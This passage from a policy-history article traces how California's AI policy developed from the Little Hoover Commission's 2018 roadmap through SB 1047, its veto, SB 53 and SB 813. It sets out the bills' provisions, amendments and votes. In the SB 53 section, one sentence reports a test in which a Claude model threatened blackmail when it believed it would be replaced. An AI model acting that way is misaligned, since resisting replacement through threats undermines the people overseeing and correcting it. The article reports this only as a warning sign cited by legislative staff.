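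Listing a system also does not limit its use. SB 1248 would have barred state employees from relying solely on an automated system to make a decision. It failed in the appropriations process in May 2026.

### The Commission's second report

The Commission returned to the subject in December 2024 with *Artificial Intelligence and California State Government*. David Beier, who had chaired the subcommittee behind the roadmap, was the report's public advocate. *California Employees Should All Get AI Training*, a Sacramento Bee article reprinted by Government Technology, described the report as expanding on Newsom's order. By then the Commission was following the Governor's agenda at least as much as setting it.

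Industry Insider — California's *Little Hoover to Circle Back on AI in Government Report* lists nine recommendations. Most have some precedent in 2018, although several of the matches are loose:

| 2024 recommendation | Closest request in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| 1. A state AI computing center | No. 8, support for AI research |
| 2. A state AI council | No. 7, an AI commission |
| 3. General-purpose generative AI tools for state workers | None |
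| 4. Fewer barriers to adoption | No. 4, agency plans for using AI |
| 5. Better procurement and risk assessment | Purchasing rules, one of the five regulatory options |
| 6. Ways for workers to give input | No. 5, consulting workers and unions |
| 7. Public education about the state's AI tools | Public engagement, outside the numbered list |
| 8. A select committee of the Legislature | None |
| 9. Generative AI safeguards for all technologies with "significant risk" | None |

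The council is the clearest repeat, but it would oversee how government used AI rather than develop projects. The new list omits the cabinet adviser, the chief AI officers and the mandatory agency plans. The Commission had asked for the adviser and the plans again after 2018, so it either gave up on them or thought the council would be enough.

Recommendation 9 of the new report would extend the safeguards for generative AI to all risky technology. Of the report's recommendations, it would have the most effect on a program like COMPAS. Newsom's purchasing guidelines cover generative AI, so an older scoring system can fall outside them even if it affects someone's freedom.

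The computing center sounded like the most expensive idea. It resembled CalCompute, the public computing cluster in that year's SB 1047. Beier wanted universities, nonprofits and startups to be able to use the state's resources. He compared the plan to the National Institutes of Health, which does its own research and funds research by others.

The Commission also wanted basic AI training for every state employee. Brian Justie, a researcher at the UCLA Labor Center, called this "divorced from reality" and argued there was little evidence AI would make government more efficient. He also asked why anyone assumed state workers needed it. The state still planned to begin offering Poppy statewide in July 2026, after 67 departments had contributed to the pilot. This makes training look more practical than Justie allowed, but it doesn't show that AI makes government more efficient.

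As in 2018, the Commission took no position on how to regulate AI companies, but it was more specific about social needs, which the roadmap had raised mostly as questions. In a separate report, the Commission proposed using AI to help people enroll in food aid, YubaNet reported. Nearly a quarter of Californians eligible for CalFresh, the state's largest food assistance program, were not enrolled.

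The 2024 list also omits better data on threatened jobs, the subject of the roadmap's Recommendation 9. In 2026, Newsom ordered agencies to build a dashboard of AI-related job losses and review the state's policies for workers who lose their jobs, according to HSJ Chronicle's *Can CA help its workers survive the AI disruption?*. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, thought the order fell short. The dashboard would count jobs already lost, while the Commission had wanted to know which jobs were at risk, broken down by region, industry, education and age.

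The Commission scheduled a hearing for August 27, 2026, on what the state had done about the nine recommendations. When Industry Insider — California announced the hearing, the Commission had not yet named witnesses but planned to take public comment.

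## SB 1047 and the frontier AI laws that followed

In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, which was meant to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Newsom vetoed it, then signed two narrower laws, SB 53 in 2025 and SB 813 in 2026. None of the roadmap's ten recommendations dealt with catastrophic risk, so if the roadmap influenced these bills, it did so through its other passages or through the people behind it.

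### General AI in the roadmap

The Little Hoover Commission thought general AI was probably decades away and illustrated it with film characters such as HAL and Skynet. It identified deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, as the most promising route to more general systems. It expected such systems to become "better and safer over time" as they learned, whereas supporters of SB 1047 feared that more capable models could be more dangerous.

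The roadmap also had a box listing six of the 23 Asilomar principles. AI researchers and other scholars discussed the principles at a conference in California in January 2017, and the Legislature endorsed them in September 2018 through Kiley's resolution, ACR 215. One of the six called for planning for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and another for developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. The Commission left out the principle on catastrophic and existential risks.

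### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, first outlined the idea for SB 1047 in September 2023 in SB 294, which only stated an intent to legislate. He introduced SB 1047 the following February. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. According to Fortune (2024), it would have been the first US law to require companies that build large-scale AI models to do safety testing.

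The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned (trained further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could change the numbers of operations but not the dollar amounts.

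SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and publish a safety protocol with sensitive parts removed. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it; or other harms of similar severity. Developers would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of any of these.

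Developers also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies renting out enough computing power to train a covered model had to identify their customers. The Attorney General could sue over violations, but could seek the largest fines only where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. These could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

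### CalCompute

SB 1047 also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), staff argued for it by citing Washington Post figures that Meta was aiming for 350,000 specialized AI chips, while Stanford's language research group had 68. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, praised this part.

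The bill would have set up a consortium to design a public computing cluster, but only if the Legislature later provided money. The roadmap had urged California to sponsor AI research but did not propose a public computing center. The Commission first recommended one in December 2024, after SB 1047 had made the idea well known.

### Amendments, votes and veto

The Legislature changed the bill a great deal. The table's middle column shows the amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

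| Subject | March | June | Final version, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same, plus a $10 million minimum for fine-tuned versions |
| Safety standard | Rule out dangerous abilities, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
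| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Certificate from an accredited auditor before release, from 2028 | Every year, from 2026 |
| State oversight | New division in the Department of Technology | New division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, with reports going to the Attorney General |

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had recommended several of the August changes, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. Those amendments reduced developers' legal liability and removed the threat of perjury charges over safety reports. The final version also omitted rules, still in the bill in June, that required developers and computing providers to publish their prices.

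These concessions did not win over the opponents. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, but approved the final version 30 to 9 on August 29, a day after the Assembly passed it 48 to 16, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, the same day he signed SB 896 on the state's own use of generative AI. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that his concerns were about which models the bill covered. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection is at least as good a reason to cover more models as to reject the bill. Addressing the second would have required a different kind of law, based on how people use AI.

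### The case for and against

Wiener's best argument was that, without testing, nobody could rule out dangerous abilities in the next generation of models. He told the Senate committee that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 operations. More computing power improves a model's average performance fairly predictably, but its performance on any particular task much less predictably.

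Supporters could also point out that seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their systems internally and externally before release. SB 1047 would have turned such promises into legal duties. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed the bill.

The opponents' case was stronger on the details. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued in April that size is a poor measure of risk, because a small model built to cause harm can be more dangerous than a large one built responsibly. Newsom later gave a similar reason for his veto.

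Opponents also objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did to their models. Meta warned lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models" that startups rely on, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly committee's staff supported the bill but found a related problem. The original developer would have remained responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, but OpenAI had indicated that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, or pieces of text, could begin to change a model's behavior. That is about one 65-millionth of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4, which staff put at 13 trillion tokens based on leaked and possibly unreliable figures. Staff doubted that anyone could guarantee safety across that range of fine-tuning. The final "reasonable care" standard made the developer's duty more realistic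 because it did not require a guarantee.

Two other objections were weaker. CalChamber (2024) argued that the federal government was already handling the issue, and the coalition cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Chamber of Progress dismissed the dangers as "speculative fiction", although the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

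### No trace of the roadmap

The 38-page Senate Judiciary analysis and the 36-page Assembly Privacy analysis both discuss ACR 215 and the Asilomar principles at some length, but neither mentions the roadmap or the Little Hoover Commission. Senate staff added emphasis to the point that AI's risks could be catastrophic or existential, a subject the Commission had left out of its box.

The Senate analysis also lists earlier AI legislation, going back to 2018. The list includes Calderon's AB 1576, the 2019 bill with no known link to the Commission, but omits AB 976, AB 459, SB 348 and AB 594, the four bills that drew on the roadmap. Five years later, the staff of a major committee either did not know of those four bills or did not think them relevant to SB 1047.

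Other committees, including Assembly Judiciary, also considered the bill and may have mentioned the Commission. But these two analyses cover the background on AI policy at length without mentioning it, and the bill's findings do not mention it either. The overlap most likely arose because the Commission and the committee staff both knew of ACR 215.

SB 1047 also fits poorly with the roadmap's five options for regulation. It had no purchasing rules and did not single out sensitive sectors such as health. It would have required companies to publish safety protocols, which is a form of mandatory disclosure, but these would have described a company's precautions, whereas the Commission had in mind explanations of how algorithms work. The core of the bill, a duty of care enforced through lawsuits, was not one of the five options.

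The most drastic option was government approval before sale. In testimony recorded by CalMatters, Wiener denied that developers would need the government's permission to build or release a model. Assembly staff wrote that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime". This was true, but the staff's own June amendments came fairly close to creating one, because from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final version replaced the certificate with yearly audits.

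The Commission had anticipated the opposition when it warned that a careless California could create "a moat around AI that leaves the state and nation worse off", particularly if regulation slowed the country in a global race. Trade groups argued similarly in 2024 when they objected to a patchwork of state rules. The Chamber of Progress warned of a different kind of moat, which would protect the largest AI companies from new competitors. Businesses commonly object to state regulation on such grounds, so these similarities don't show that the opponents had read the roadmap.

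The roadmap's advice to learn before taking "permanent and disruptive action" also conflicted with the case for SB 1047. Senate staff quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late. The advice was easier to defend in 2018, when the Commission was thinking mainly of bias, which the state could observe and correct. It works much less well for a harm that might kill thousands of people the first time it occurs.

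### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley helped write its March 2025 draft report, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025). The draft called for evidence-based policy and weighed transparency against security. The final report, released on June 17, favored disclosure of safety practices, outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

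Wiener based SB 53 on this work. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". In an analysis published by the California Legislature, Wiener's office also traced the bill to the working group. The working group therefore shaped SB 53 in the same sense as the roadmap shaped AB 976.

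Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. The table compares the two bills, using SB 53 as amended on September 5, 2025.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Those using over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year |
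| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Harms | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
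| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training computing costs, then 30 percent | $1 million |

Under SB 53, a company largely chooses its own safety standards, but it cannot keep them secret or ignore them. It must explain how it tests for catastrophic risks and what would lead it to act. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Chamber of Progress still opposed it. A fine of $1 million is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so the law depends heavily on publicity and whistleblowers.

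SB 53 is closer than SB 1047 to the roadmap's option of requiring disclosure by law. The roadmap anticipated this approach, but the bill's documented origins are the veto of SB 1047 and the working group. SB 53 also revived CalCompute, again as a consortium that depends on later funding. The consortium's 14 members were to report by January 1, 2027, and to place the computing cluster within the University of California if possible.

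Expectations about general AI had changed a great deal by then. The committee's staff wrote that the end of the race to build it "may not be far away", though they noted that some experts disagreed. They also listed warning signs from tests. In one test, a Claude model threatened blackmail when researchers led it to believe it would be replaced.

### SB 813 and outside auditors

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 returned to the question of who should check the companies' work. The March 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have let private organizations certify AI models and given companies immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by certified models. This would have given companies a strong reason to get their models certified, but left injured people with fewer ways to seek compensation.

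The Senate Appropriations Committee held SB 813 under submission in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. McNerney revived it with amendments in January 2026. One later version, described in the California Legislature's *SB 813*, would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission with the power to approve auditors. The roadmap's Recommendation 7 also called for an AI commission, but that one was supposed to develop projects for state services.

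The Legislature passed SB 813 on August 30, 2026, with six votes against it in the Assembly and none in the Senate. Newsom signed it on September 9. The law directs the state to set up a system for approving "independent verification organizations", outside bodies qualified to assess AI models, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. A related bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. The two bills address a gap left when SB 53 dropped its audit requirement. The roadmap had suggested industry standards and government approval, but not private auditors approved by the state.

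### The same people, years later

Some people and groups named in the roadmap appear again in 2024 and 2025. Its list of experts included Fei-Fei Li and Jack Clark. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, which hosted the Asilomar conference, had supported AB 976 in 2019. If these people and groups carried the Commission's ideas forward, the roadmap could have had influence that would not appear in any bill analysis.

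Li has the clearest connection to a later law because she helped write the working group's report, which led to SB 53. In April 2024, Senate staff quoted her on how far public research had fallen behind industry, which supported the case for CalCompute. But that August she opposed SB 1047 in a Fortune opinion piece, arguing that it would hurt open-source developers and academic researchers. Newsom then chose her to work on the report. By that time she was one of the best-known AI researchers in the world and had already served on his Future of Work Commission, so he probably would have known of her without the 2018 list.

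Clark's connection is less direct. Anthropic pushed for changes to SB 1047 and later supported SB 53, but the company's positions do not show what Clark himself contributed or whether he remembered the roadmap.

The Future of Life Institute supported SB 1047 in April 2024 but asked for stronger provisions, with mandatory outside or state audits, no $500 million minimum for damage, and limits on private donations to CalCompute. The June amendments made audits mandatory, a change Senate staff had also suggested. The June analysis does not list the institute among the bill's supporters, perhaps only because it had not sent a new letter. Its concern with catastrophic risk predated the roadmap, since the Asilomar conference took place almost two years before the Commission published.

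The Commission set out to list leading experts, so anyone looking for such experts a few years later would have found some of the same people. They also disagreed about SB 1047, which makes it harder to see them as pursuing a shared agenda from 2018. A statement from one of them crediting the Commission, like the one committee staff made about AB 976, would be better evidence of its influence.
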